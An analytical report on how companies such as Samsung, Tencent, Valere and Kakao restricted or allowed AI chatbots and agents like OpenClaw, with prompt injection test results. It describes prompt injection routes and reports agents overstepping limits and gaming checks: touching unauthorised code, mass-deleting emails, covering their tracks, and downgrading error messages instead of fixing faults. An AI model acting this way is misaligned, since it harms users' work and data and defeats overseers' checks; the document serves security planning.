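By 2026 Samsung could buy protections that ordinary ChatGPT accounts had lacked in early 2023. OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) lists data protection, user and access management, and security controls. Access management lets a company decide, for example, who has an account and close it when they leave. Han (2026), in *SamsungElectronics Completes Rollout of 'OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Enterprise Versions'*, reported that such features had addressed the worry about leaks, but this is weak independent support because Han's passage closely follows OpenAI's announcement.

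Better contracts don't explain the timing well either. In the same week that the ban became public, Gordon reported that OpenAI would by default exclude business subscribers' conversations from training, so one important protection was coming almost as soon as the ban began. It didn't fully address Samsung's objection, which was about storage, because a supplier can promise not to train on a file and still keep a copy. It is not public whether the 2026 contracts let Samsung delete its data or limit how long suppliers keep it.

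The pressure from the business is much better documented. In a New Year address in 2026, Samsung's executive chairman, Lee Jae-yong, called for AI throughout the company's work. *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (Nam, 2026) reported that the company opened up to outside AI services after Lee more recently called for their faster adoption. On 9 June Samsung announced that all its affiliates would introduce such services. The plan included AI training for about 2,300 executives, according to *Samsung Launches 'AI Transformation' Across All Subsidiaries* (Song, 2026). Samsung's stated reasons for the decision in the devices division were productivity, faster decisions and competitiveness.

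Samsung also has a commercial relationship with OpenAI. In October 2025 it announced a letter of intent to supply memory chips for Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. TechBriefly reported that Samsung also signed a deal in late 2025 to resell ChatGPT Enterprise in Korea. Yang reported in *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation* that the head of OpenAI Korea spoke in September 2026 of joint production and research on new chips. OpenAI said the next day that it had nothing new to announce, and Samsung said it could not confirm information about customers.

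The supply relationship doesn't explain well why Samsung lifted the ban, because Samsung opened access to rival products from Google and Anthropic on the same day. A large potential customer probably had some influence, and the relationship could help explain why OpenAI won such a large contract. But no published evidence shows that either company made one deal depend on the other.

The public record therefore supports competitive pressure as the main reason Samsung lifted the ban. Better contracts and controls made the decision easier to defend, but Samsung has not shown that they met the condition it set in 2023. In *We Need ChatGPT and Gemini*, Song (2026) quotes Choi Byung-ho of Korea University as saying that security risks naturally exist and that companies adopt AI because they judge the benefits to be very large. Samsung was still recruiting people to manage AI security that month.

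That can be a good reason. If an agent or chatbot becomes much more useful, a board may reasonably accept more residual risk in return. But it should say so and record the larger risk appetite, because a board that believes the original danger has gone will probably stop looking for leaks.

It is also unclear who at Samsung accepted the extra risk. Lee pushed for wider adoption, and Roh Tae-moon, who runs the devices division, presented the decision publicly. Samsung's *Tech for All > Security* describes a Security Council that discusses major security policies, but the coverage of the June announcements doesn't mention the council. Samsung hasn't published what would make it restrict the tools again.

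### The chip division and the move to agents

Reports differ on when the chip division got access. On 11 June Nam reported that the division had not settled a schedule. TechBriefly later reported that the division already used Claude and had opened access to ChatGPT on 12 June, with Gemini to follow later in the year. On 21 June OpenAI announced that ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex would be available to all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea, including chip staff, and to the devices division worldwide.

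At least part of the chip division had started earlier. In May its System LSI business, which designs phone processors, gave software developers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and later extended it to chip design. Jeong (2026), in *Samsung accelerates SoC design in South Korea with Claude, narrowing Qualcomm gap*, reported that the business has an estimated 6,000 staff, compared with about 52,000 across all of Qualcomm, its rival.

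With Claude Code, the business finished a checking job in about two days instead of the month or more it had expected. But TechRadar's *Samsung thinks Claude Code can help it boost chip design* also described worrying mistakes. The agent tried to change circuit code it had no authority to touch, undid finished work unrelated to its task, and lowered the severity of an error message instead of fixing the fault. Samsung's engineers now check everything the agent produces before anyone uses it.

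None of these mistakes is a leak. The 2023 rules addressed the risk that a person might type a secret into an AI tool, so limiting prompt length made some sense. But a coding agent can open files itself, and it can damage work without sending anything outside the company. Training staff not to paste in source code does little about either problem. It helps to have engineers check the agent's work, provided they keep reading closely, and to block the agent from changing files outside its task.

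With Codex, OpenAI's agent, these questions apply to many more people. Codex can write and debug code, but OpenAI also promotes it to staff who don't program, as a way to build internal tools and automated workflows. The Decoder's *Samsung rolls out ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex to employees in South Korea* describes a feature that lets a user carry out a task once and have the agent repeat it. Someone in marketing could use this to automate a weekly report and might not notice if the agent started copying figures from the wrong file.

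The June permission therefore reached well beyond what Samsung had restricted in 2023. The published accounts of the trial name ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude but not Codex, which Samsung may have assessed separately. Any company in this position should assess such a tool separately, starting in a sandbox, just as it would re-authorise approved software that gains agent features.

### Tencent's eight days

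On 26 November 2026 a human resources team at Tencent told staff about a trial of new limits on their use of AI. Companies usually measure this use in tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. From 1 December, staff in non-technical jobs such as product management and operations could use only 10% of their token allowance on outside models. In *限制员工使用外部模型遭质疑，腾讯HR部门发全员信道歉*, 杨 (2026) gave the example of an allowance of 700, with 70 for outside models and 630 for Tencent's own Hunyuan HY4. For staff at subsidiaries, the default share for outside models was zero. From 1 January everyone would use Hunyuan by default and have to apply to use any other model.

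Staff objected on Tencent's internal forum and messaging app. ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Just Apologized to Employees and Scrapped Plans to Restrict External AI* (2026) reported that employees posted examples from their own work to show what the limits would disrupt. The team spoke with people in different jobs, and on 4 December it suspended the trial and apologised. The percentage limits would end on 7 December. From January, departments would divide their token budgets themselves, with no restriction on the type of model.

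The team admitted that it had done too little research beforehand and had not respected employees' choices enough, and that limits based on job type did not fit the way Tencent now works. In its apology, reproduced in full in 凤凰网's *腾讯HR就Token额度试点致歉 12月7日起取消外部模型额度限制* (2026), the team discusses budgets and encourages staff to prefer Hunyuan, but doesn't mention leaks or security.

Tencent had a clear interest in promoting its own model. It had released Hy4 on 4 November and a cheaper version, Hy4 flash, on 16 November. 证券时报's *腾讯致歉* reported that, by Tencent's own measure, Hy4 flash cost about a twentieth as much per task as Hy4. Staff who used it for routine work could have saved the company a lot of money. Many staff blamed the Hunyuan team for the limits, but the human resources team wrote that the plan was its own.

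### What staff objections can and cannot show

People assessing a tool's risks usually consider what could go wrong if staff use it, and less often what work becomes slower or impossible if they can't. Tencent's staff supplied that second kind of information within days, at almost no cost to the company. They also exposed a mistake in how the policy grouped people. Job titles are a poor guide to which model someone needs, since a product manager might need a strong outside model to build a prototype, while an engineer might need only a cheap one to tidy up comments in code.

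Objections can also warn of shadow AI. An employee who explains in detail how a daily task depends on a tool has a strong motive to keep using it. A company is much better off learning this on an open forum than from a later leak.

But objections are little evidence of how likely a leak is. People who feel strongly are more likely to post, and heavy users have the most to lose from a ban. Customers whose data might leak don't have accounts on the forum. A thousand complaints can show that a ban burdens staff without showing that it is unnecessary. Samsung's own surveys didn't measure how often anyone leaked data either. In 2023 most respondents thought generative AI was a security risk, and in 2026 Samsung asked staff which AI service they preferred.

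Tencent could safely reverse its policy in a week because the limits seem to have been about money. If departments overspend in January, Tencent can cut their budgets in February. A company that lets employees enter source code into outside tools can't take that code back. Before lifting a ban, it therefore needs evidence about leaks as well as inconvenience. Its board could still respond to objections within a week by granting exceptions for work that involves no confidential information.

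### Do bans just drive use underground?

People who oppose bans often argue that employees will ignore them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Bring Your Own AI* takes this position and says companies should give staff guidelines and let them experiment. It draws on research with more than 70 data and technology executives at 50 organisations, carried out between late 2023 and August 2024. The executives' experience is useful evidence that staff bring unapproved tools to work, but executives see only part of what their staff do, and interviews with them can't measure how much hidden use a ban causes. The research also predates the spread of agents, which increase the risk because an unapproved agent may act with all of an employee's logins, as companies found with OpenClaw in early 2026.

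More recent figures from Korea cover approved use. OpenAI told Yang that the number of ChatGPT Enterprise users at Korean companies and institutions had grown about 28-fold in the year to the end of August 2026, but gave no absolute numbers. It also said that in late 2025 South Korea had more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any other country outside the United States. Some of the new enterprise users had probably used personal accounts for work before, but we can't tell how many from these figures.

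Whether a ban backfires by pushing employees to use AI tools in secret depends on how many do so and how much more likely each becomes to leak something. Suppose 600 employees use an outside chatbot openly, the company bans it, and 150 carry on with personal accounts. If each remains as likely to leak something as before, the ban cuts leaks by three-quarters. It increases leaks only if each hidden user is more than four times as likely to leak as an open one. That is possible, because hidden users have no logs, training or business contract to protect them, but it would need evidence.

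Samsung's experience gives the claim little support. The known leaks happened soon after Samsung allowed ChatGPT with few safeguards, not during a ban. Samsung has published no figures on unapproved use between 2023 and 2026, so we don't know how well staff obeyed the ban.

A better argument against long bans is that, even when a ban reduces leaks, controlled access can reduce them further and let staff keep a useful tool. Suppose the company instead buys a business version with training and filters, all 600 employees use it, and each is a tenth as likely to leak as before. The expected number of leaks is then the same as from 60 unprotected users, compared with 150 under the ban.

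Samsung could not easily have chosen controlled access in May 2023, because OpenAI had only just announced the protections for business subscribers. The ban was reasonable then, but it became harder to justify as better contracts and controls became available. To judge when its own ban has reached that point, a company could count attempts to reach blocked AI sites and survey staff anonymously every quarter about their use of AI tools. The counts will miss use on personal phones and some people will lie in the survey, but a rise in both attempts and reported use would be a good reason to test an approved alternative.

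## The OpenClaw bans of early 2026

Unlike the services Samsung and Tencent were deciding about, which large suppliers run, OpenClaw is free software that an employee can install without a contract or help from the IT department. In late January and February 2026, companies in several countries told staff to keep it off work machines. Most did not publish how their bans would end. An exception was Valere, a software company that banned OpenClaw as soon as an employee mentioned it and had a team testing it a week later.

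### What OpenClaw is and what it can reach

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger launched in 2025. It runs on the user's computer and connects a language model to the files, programs and accounts there. The user sends a request through a messaging app such as WhatsApp, and the agent keeps working until it has finished the task. It can read emails, manage calendars, organise files and run commands, according to *AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026).

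OpenClaw needs a great deal of access to do all this. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* lists every file and folder on the system, browser history and cookies, passwords, and the secret keys that programs use to log in to one another. Cookies keep a browser logged in, so an agent that can use them can often enter the company's email or cloud storage as the employee, without a password. A company that allows OpenClaw on a developer's laptop therefore gives it access to almost everything that developer can open.

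Anyone who gains control of the agent gains the same access. An attacker can do this by prompt injection through an email or web page, or through skills, the add-ons that users install to give the agent new abilities. Veracode's *Clawing For Scraps* cites a 2 February report by Jason Meller of the security company 1Password, who found that the most downloaded skill on OpenClaw's marketplace was malicious and part of a wider campaign. Users could also set up the agent almost any way they liked. "The only rule is that it has no rules," Ben Seri of Zafran Security told Fortune (2026).

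OpenClaw has also caused trouble with no attacker involved. Immersive Labs reports that after a software engineer gave OpenClaw access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts. Palazzolo's *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* reports that OpenClaw started mass-deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on making AI do what people intend.

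A few embarrassing stories are weak evidence of how often such things happen, and many of the warnings came from companies that sell security products. But the project's own security adviser, Jamieson O'Reilly, was just as cautious. In Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*, he says no set-up is perfectly secure and that he would "by no means" give an OpenClaw agent unfettered access to his business.

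### How five companies responded

WIRED described several companies' responses in February, in a report that Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes at length. Massive sells internet proxy tools and has 20 employees. On 26 January, before anyone there had installed the agent, its chief executive, Jason Grad, told staff to keep it off company hardware and away from work-linked accounts. Grad called the software unvetted and high-risk but cited no harm to Massive. Those concerns were enough to justify a ban, because banning a tool disrupts little when nobody depends on it yet.

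Grad was right to include accounts. A Meta executive warned his team that anyone who put OpenClaw on their usual work laptop could be fired. Taken literally, that warning covers only the laptop, so an employee could run OpenClaw on a home computer and connect it to a work email account, where it could do much of the same damage. The executive spoke anonymously about an order to his own team, so the report is weak evidence of a company-wide policy, although headlines named Meta as a whole.

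Valere builds software for clients that include Johns Hopkins University. On 29 January an employee posted about OpenClaw in an internal channel for new technology that might be worth trying, and the company's president quickly replied that it was strictly banned. Guy Pistone, the chief executive, feared that the agent could get from one developer's machine into cloud services and clients' data, including credit card details and source code. He was also worried by how good it was at cleaning up some of its actions, which could make an incident hard to reconstruct.

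A week later Pistone let Valere's research team run OpenClaw on an employee's old computer to look for flaws and fixes. The team recommended limiting who can give the agent orders and putting a password on its control panel before connecting it to the internet. These steps make it harder for a stranger to command the agent directly, but they don't prevent an attack the researchers themselves described, in which a user asks for a summary of the inbox and one of the emails tells the agent to send a hacker copies of the user's files. The researchers wrote that users have to "accept that the bot can be tricked". Pistone still thought safeguards could make OpenClaw secure enough for business and gave a team 60 days to investigate.

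Another company in WIRED's report relied on an existing rule that allowed only about 15 approved programs on its computers. Such a list can block a new agent from the day it appears, even if nobody on the security team has heard of it. It works less well against agent features added to an approved program. It also keeps out useful software, so staff need a quick way to request additions.

Dubrink, a compliance software company, set aside a separate machine for trying OpenClaw. *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, by Sophos's head of security, McKerchar, argues that staff are likely to break a ban if they have no alternative, and recommends offering them safe tools and a way to experiment. A separate machine is a cheap way to let staff experiment and may reduce their use of unapproved AI tools. But if the machine holds no real email or source code, tests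 on it can't show whether the agent is safe with them.

### Naver, Kakao and Danggeun

Three Korean internet companies had banned OpenClaw by 8 February: the search engine company Naver, KakaoTalk's operator Kakao, which runs the messaging app, and the second-hand marketplace Danggeun. Kakao told Seo that it had restricted the agent on its internal network and work devices to protect its information. Danggeun also blocked Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw agents. Users quoted by The Asia Business Daily praised the agent's usefulness, and one urged people to build and test with it as much as they could.

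Bizhankook's *'AI-Focused' Naver and Kakao* attributes the bans to a judgement that current security systems could not adequately control agents with access to internal systems and data. It cites a warning from the network company Cisco that such agents can create hidden routes for leaks. Many companies use software to scan outgoing messages and files for confidential material, but the software has difficulty catching an agent that works through an employee's accounts, because what the agent sends can look like the employee's ordinary work.

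Within months, two of the three companies seemed to have changed their minds about agents. In June, Anthropic (2026) announced that Naver had deployed Claude Code across its entire engineering organisation, where thousands of engineers were using it. Kakao made OpenClaw work with PlayMCP, its platform for connecting AI services to outside tools. DigitalToday reported that OpenClaw users could use Kakao's calendar, maps and gift services through PlayMCP, along with about 200 tools from other developers. None of the three appears to have announced an end to its ban on OpenClaw.

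Naver's two decisions are consistent if it objected to software that employees install and configure themselves. Claude Code can also read files and run commands, so it carries some of the same risks, but Naver chose it as a company, knows who supplies it, and can set the same limits for every engineer. If Naver instead objected because no existing security system could control any agent, something must have changed between February and June, and Naver hasn't published what changed. The only reasons in the announcement by Anthropic, which sold Naver the tool, are productivity and a wider choice of coding tools.

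Kakao's decisions are easier to reconcile because they concern different people's computers. The ban protects Kakao's own network, while PlayMCP serves outside users who have already chosen to run OpenClaw on their machines. To protect these users, Kakao has them connect the agent with a one-time token that expires after ten minutes, and lets them disconnect it at any time in the settings. The token makes it harder to steal a user's login during set-up, but it doesn't stop an agent from later following a hidden instruction to misuse the calendar. Kakao therefore lets customers take a risk that it has refused on its own network, and it should explain that risk to them plainly.

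### Banning a product and banning a class of agents

A ban on a named product is quick to write, and employees can easily tell whether it applies. An IT department can block the program the same evening. Such a ban suits the first days after a risky tool appears, when nobody has had time to write a more general rule.

Product names can change, though. Grad's message of 26 January referred to "Clawdbot", which was renamed Moltbot soon afterwards, at Anthropic's request, and then OpenClaw by the end of the month. Kakao covered this by including the old names in its notice. Competing products are harder to cover. By late March Nvidia, Perplexity and others were promoting safer agents for similar work, and a ban that named only OpenClaw didn't apply to them.

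Meta's experience shows a larger gap in the OpenClaw bans. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) reports that one of Meta's in-house agents, similar to OpenClaw, posted advice on an internal forum without an employee's approval. A second employee followed the advice, and this reportedly gave staff access to sensitive company and customer information. The executive's order to keep OpenClaw off work laptops could not have prevented this, because the agent was Meta's own.

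A class ban avoids these problems by describing what an agent can do and reach. But if the description is too broad, it forbids tools the company wants. A rule against "AI agents that can run commands" would have stopped OpenClaw in February and also Naver's use of Claude Code in June. A more useful rule would say when such an agent is acceptable:

*No AI agent may run commands or use logged-in accounts where it can reach company data, unless the company manages its settings, enforces limits that the agent cannot change, and keeps a record of its actions somewhere the agent cannot alter.*

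This rule would forbid OpenClaw, under any name, on an ordinary work laptop or on a home computer with a work account connected. Claude Code would be acceptable if the company met the three conditions. Staff could still experiment on a separate machine with no company data or accounts, which the rule would not cover. Meta's in-house agent would have had to meet the same conditions as any other agent, but it could still have posted bad advice unless its limits required a person to approve each post.

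The drawback of a class rule is that someone has to judge each product against it, and employees can't always tell how an agent works. A company can ban the product by name on the first day, then replace that ban with a class rule a few weeks later, once its security staff understand what made the product dangerous.

### What NemoClaw changed

In March 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA unveiled NemoClaw, a way to run agents such as OpenClaw within limits, at its GTC conference. The Korean software company Hancom says NemoClaw uses a component called OpenShell to isolate the space in which the agent runs. OpenAlternative's directory entry *NemoClaw* describes a collection of open blueprints that combine models, agent software and controls based on written policies.

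Isolation puts the agent in a sandbox, where it starts with none of the employee's files or passwords. Written access rules then list what it may have, such as one project folder and the address of one internal server. Software outside the agent enforces the list, so an email that tricks the agent can't give it access to another folder. With this design, a company can decide whether it would accept the loss of one folder, rather than whether it trusts OpenClaw with a whole computer, as it had to in February.

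Suppose a company runs OpenClaw in a sandbox to summarise an employee's email and send replies. A hacker emails the employee with instructions for the agent to forward last month's contracts. The sandbox keeps the agent out of the contracts folder, but if a contract is attached to an old message, the agent can forward it through the email account it has permission to use. The company could prevent this by letting the agent write drafts but not send them, though this would be less convenient.

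The table compares the main objections of early 2026 with what isolation and enforced access rules can do about them.

| Objection | How far the design answers it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can reach every file and password on the computer | Mostly, if the rules are narrow | Whatever the task requires is still exposed |
| It can send data out unnoticed | Partly, by blocking addresses that are not on the list | Data can leave through permitted channels such as email |
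| Hidden instructions can take it over | Not answered, though an attack can do less damage | The agent can misuse anything it has permission to use |
| Skills may be malicious | Partly, because a skill runs within the same limits | Someone still has to check each skill |
| The agent makes destructive mistakes | Only where the rules make data read-only | It can delete anything it has permission to delete |
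| It may cover its tracks | Only if the company keeps logs outside the sandbox | Someone has to read the logs |

Everything in the middle column depends on the sandbox working and on someone writing sensible rules. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of NemoClaw. *Why Nvidia's NemoClaw signals the true enterprise agent era* (Chaudhary, 2026) offers an opinion rather than test results. A useful test would run the same attacks on OpenClaw with and without NemoClaw and count how often data got out. It should also have a current model try to break out of the sandbox, since the UK network tests showed that models are quickly getting better at attacks. Until someone publishes such a test, a company that wants to use NemoClaw has to run its own.

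OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August, added stronger sandboxing, permissions based on each user's role, approval steps and better records of what the agent did. Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, judged that it increasingly had the capabilities to meet the security objections, "but not necessarily by default". Two companies can therefore run the same version with very different protection, so a policy should name the settings that have to be on instead of simply permitting "OpenClaw 2.0 or later".

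In September the OpenClaw Foundation released an early version of OpenClaw Enterprise, a project that began at OpenAI and that the foundation developed with Red Hat and NVIDIA. In the foundation's announcement, *OpenClaw Enterprise*, Lin (2026) describes it as ready for internal pilots, but writes that IT departments in most organisations still ban agents like OpenClaw by default, mainly because there is no common standard for security and governance. This is believable partly because it is awkward for a project trying to win companies over, though Lin gives no figures and the new product is meant to address the lack of a standard. OpenAI is less cautious and already runs OpenClaw agents with full access to codebases. One of its engineers describes an agent that finds a fault, writes the fix and merges it into the product. In November, Perry (2026), in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged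 access problem for security teams*, still considered the agent very useful but a major security challenge.

### Sixty days, with refusal as the default

Valere's response can serve as a general procedure for handling a promising but dangerous tool. The company banned OpenClaw immediately, tested it on a dedicated machine, and gave a team a deadline for finding out whether the company could use it safely. The default was to refuse the tool, and Pistone told WIRED that Valere would "forgo it" if securing the agent looked likely to take too long.

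Each part makes up for a weakness in another. The ban removes the pressure to decide quickly, since nobody is running the agent on client data in the meantime. The deadline makes the ban less likely to drift on for years, as Samsung's did. Giving the work to a team means someone has to report back. The default determines what happens if the evidence is poor or the team is too busy to finish. Without it, a deadline can pass and leave staff unsure whether the ban still applies.

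Valere doesn't appear to have published the outcome of the investigation, although the 60 days must have run out by the end of April. The procedure's design is sensible, but without the outcome we can't say whether it led to a good decision.

The main danger in the design is that a deadline can push a team towards approval. A team that has spent two months on a tool will want something to show for it, and asking for more time can look like failure. Valere's team also had reason to think approval would be welcome, because Pistone, its chief executive, had said publicly that safeguards could make the agent more secure and that whoever worked out how to make it secure for businesses would "have a winner". Refusing by default protects the company if the team does nothing, but not if the team recommends approval on day 59 because a few tests went well.

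A few good tests are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose the team sends the agent 100 emails with hidden instructions and it obeys none of them. A common rule of thumb is that the highest plausible failure rate, at 95% confidence, is three divided by the number of trials, or 3% here. If the company expects 50 such emails a year, the agent could still obey one or two of them. The team would need 500 trials without a failure to bring that figure down to 0.3 a year. Even that is optimistic, because real attackers keep changing their emails until one works.

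The best protection is to set the pass mark before testing starts. In this example, the board might require that no data leave the sandbox during 500 varied attacks, at least half of them chosen by an outside tester. The team would then report whether the agent passed, and someone who gains nothing from a launch would make the decision. The board could allow one extension, but only if the team says which test is unfinished and how long it will take. The ban would stay in force throughout, so the extra time would slightly inconvenience the company but expose no client data.

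Refusal by default has the opposite weakness, because a 60-day investigation can become a permanent ban if nobody looks at the question again after the team disbands. This matters for software that changes as fast as OpenClaw. NVIDIA unveiled NemoClaw while Valere's team was probably still at work, and version 2.0 arrived about four months after the deadline. If Valere refused in April because the agent lacked proper permissions for different users, that reason was out of date by September. A company that refuses an agent should therefore record which tests the agent failed and name someone to repeat them when a new version is said to fix the problem.

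## The advice to block AI browsers

In December 2025 the advisory firm Gartner told companies' security chiefs to block all AI browsers "in the foreseeable future". Its report, *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, came out several weeks before the OpenClaw bans and raised a similar worry about agents with an employee's logins. OpenClaw is a separate program, so a company can keep it off its computers, but the features Gartner wanted to block were already appearing in browsers that companies had approved years earlier.

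### What Gartner advised

Gartner defines an AI browser by two features, according to DecisionMarketing's *Gartner urges brands to block agentic AI browsers ‘now’*. The first is a sidebar that can summarise, search or translate the page on screen, using AI services from the browser's developer. The second is an agent that can move around websites and complete tasks, especially on sites where the user is logged in. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas have both.

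The two parts create different risks. The sidebar may send the open page, other tabs and the browsing history to the developer's cloud, and the company can't get them back. The agent may fall for prompt injection from a web page or give away a password on a phishing site. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* also lists harms that don't involve an attacker. For example, the agent could book the wrong flight, or employees could have it complete their compulsory security training.

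Gartner allowed exceptions. A company could first assess the security of the AI service behind the browser. If the service was too risky, the company should stop staff from installing the browser. If it was acceptable, the company should warn staff that anything on screen might go to the developer, and tell them to keep highly sensitive material out of the open tab. Particle.news' *Gartner Urges CISOs to Block AI Browsers Over Security Risks* adds that Gartner wanted enforced usage policies, limited privileges for the agent and active monitoring.

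Gartner was vague about when the block should end. Infosecurity Magazine reported that it should last until companies could adequately manage the risks, and that companies with a low risk tolerance might need to keep it longer. Thurrott reported that Gartner expected it to take "years, not months" just to understand the risks. Like Samsung's 2023 ban, the reported advice did not specify what a governance board should measure or when it should review the block.

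### AI features in browsers that companies already allow

Thurrott pointed out that Microsoft Edge, which comes with Windows, already met Gartner's definition, and that Google was racing to give Chrome similar abilities. A company that followed the advice literally would have had to block Edge. If it blocked only Comet and Atlas, a routine update to Chrome could later add the same kind of agent. An add-on, such as Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, can also give an ordinary copy of Chrome an agent.

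The problem extends beyond browsers. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* lists AI features inside Microsoft 365, Slack and Zoom. An assistant that reads incoming email and can reply to it has much the same weakness as an AI browser, but Gartner's definition doesn't cover it.

Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma Browser* argues that blocking Comet or Atlas may be straightforward, while restricting Chrome is much harder for most organisations. Palo Alto Networks also found a flaw that let a browser extension hijack the Gemini sidebar in Chrome. It sells a competing browser, so it gains from doubts about Chrome. An organisation may be able to keep Chrome and turn off only the agent, as long as the setting stays in place after each update.

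### A rule based on three abilities

As with OpenClaw, a rule can describe what makes these agents dangerous instead of naming products. They act while logged in to company accounts, read pages that outsiders can write to, and can send data out of the company. An agent with all three abilities can read an outsider's hidden instruction, look up something private and pass it on. Removing any one of the three prevents this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses a stricter standard, describing any agent as exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf.

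A company could write the rule like this:

*No AI agent may act in a session logged in to a company account, read material that outsiders can write to, and send data outside the company, unless the governance board has approved that combination for that task.*

The rule applies equally to Comet, an Edge agent, a Chrome add-on and the email assistant. It allows an agent to compare flight prices in a browser with no company logins, because the agent has nothing private to reveal. It also allows an agent that works only inside the company's own holiday-booking system, unless outsiders can put text there.

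The rule leaves gaps that need other rules. A sidebar with no agent can still send a confidential page to the sidebar's developer, so the company must also say which data may go to which AI supplier. An agent that books the wrong flight may have broken no rule, and a spending limit or a person's approval would help more with such mistakes.

This kind of rule takes more work to enforce than a list of products, because somebody has to assess each product, change its settings and check them again after updates. Suppose 15 of a company's 60 approved products gain or change agent features each quarter, and each takes half a day to assess. That is seven and a half days of skilled work every quarter, not counting any testing of attacks.

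A secure enterprise browser can make enforcement easier by letting a company control centrally which sites staff can open and what they can copy or download. In Google's *Complimentary 2026 Gartner® Market Guide for Secure Enterprise Browsers*, Gartner estimates that only about 10% of organisations use one and expects 25% to do so by 2028. The rest have to rely on the settings in ordinary browsers. In *Should Organizations Block AI Browsers?* (Alger, 2025), Randolph Barr, head of security at Cequence Security, says that independent audits and a way to disable built-in extensions completely should be minimum requirements for regulated or sensitive work.

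Home computers are even harder to control. Barr expects employees to try AI browsers on their own devices first and then bring the habit to work, partly through features that synchronise a browser between devices. Neither a product ban nor a rule about abilities will stop this unless the company also blocks logins to its accounts from devices it doesn't manage.

### The case against a block, and the case for buying time

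Security Boulevard makes the fullest argument that a block can't work. It says that employees already paste confidential text into chatbots in ordinary browser tabs, that prompt injection threatens every kind of agent, and that people under pressure to produce more will find a way round any block. It sums up the problem as "you cannot ban Microsoft." Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4 took a milder view. He told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans are rarely sustainable in the long term and that companies should assess the AI service behind each browser.

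Much of this argument is right about product lists. But if email and chat software carry the same danger, that is a reason to write a broader rule. An AI browser with access to the company's bank is still no safer. Security Boulevard recommends buying specialised security tools instead and names several, but gives no evidence of how many attacks they stop.

Other critics objected to Gartner's conditions for exceptions. In TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*, Will Tran of the software security company Spin.AI said that vendors won't let customers audit how their models work or process prompts. Akhil Verghese, who runs an AI consultancy, doubted that anyone could keep up with changes to the terms of service. These are good objections to the exceptions, but they support the block, because a company that can't assess the service can't meet Gartner's first condition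 for allowing the browser.

The argument in Gartner's favour is that companies lose little by blocking AI browsers while the product is immature, and that safeguards may improve in the meantime. They lost little in December 2025, when Thurrott judged that no AI browser automated tasks well. Hale (2026) reported in *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* that agents still weren't very good at browsing on their own as late as September 2026, although newer models have come out since.

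A company can settle most of this disagreement by collecting its own data. It could give a small group an agent for tasks that need no company login and measure how many hours they save. If they save very little, the company loses little by keeping the block. It could also count attempts to install blocked browsers and logins from unmanaged devices, to estimate how far the critics are right about people getting round the block.

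Blocking AI browsers until safeguards improve makes sense only if the safeguards do improve. Test results from the past year show how much they have.

### Prompt injection a year later

Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into a web form, and the database ran them. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so the database never treats a visitor's text as a command. A language model has no such separation because it reads its instructions and the web page as one stream of text. The UK's NCSC warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may therefore never be fully fixed the way the database attack was, and advised developers to limit the damage a successful attack can do. OpenAI also admitted that month that it may never fully solve the problem, according to The Decoder.

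Few experts were optimistic before that. Willison (2025) quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier as writing in August that no AI agents were secure against these attacks. A governance board has to judge whether the attacks have become rare enough for a particular use.

The table shows results Anthropic has published for several of its models since late 2025. The safeguards in the last column are extra software that checks what the agent reads or does.

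| Model and setting | Attacker | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser, late 2025 | Adapts its attacks; 100 tries per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen, February 2026 | Up to 200 tries | 17.8% on one try, 78.6% by the 200th | 57.1% by the 200th |
| Fable 5.1, browser, September 2026 | Attacks developed on an older model; 10 tries in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% | 0% |
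| Fable 5.1, operating a computer screen, September 2026 | Adapts its attacks; 200 tries in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, September 2026 | Stronger adaptive attacker; 200 tries in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The browser results look much better than they did a year ago, but part of the fall from 8.0% to 2.64% may reflect an easier test. In 2025 the attacker could adapt its attacks to the model being tested, while the 2026 browser test used attacks from earlier work against Opus 4.7. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

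The number of tries also matters a lot. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 tries in one coding test but did badly when it operated a screen. In September, Fable 5.1 resisted nearly every attack when it operated a screen, but in the coding test the attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios, even with safeguards on. The two coding tests used different attackers, and Anthropic considers the newer one much more powerful than a real attacker would be, because it trained on the scenarios in the test. Even so, a good result for one kind of work is a poor guide to results for another.

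Tests by outsiders also give a mixed picture. The security firm Gray Swan built a test from 1,804 attacks that people had devised in public competitions. Given 15 tries, an attacker had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against the most resistant model from any other developer, and between 24% and 53% against most others. The risk therefore depends heavily on which model a browser uses. OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of attacks hidden in outside material, so about one in 35 succeeded (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). OpenAI's test and Gray Swan's are not comparable.

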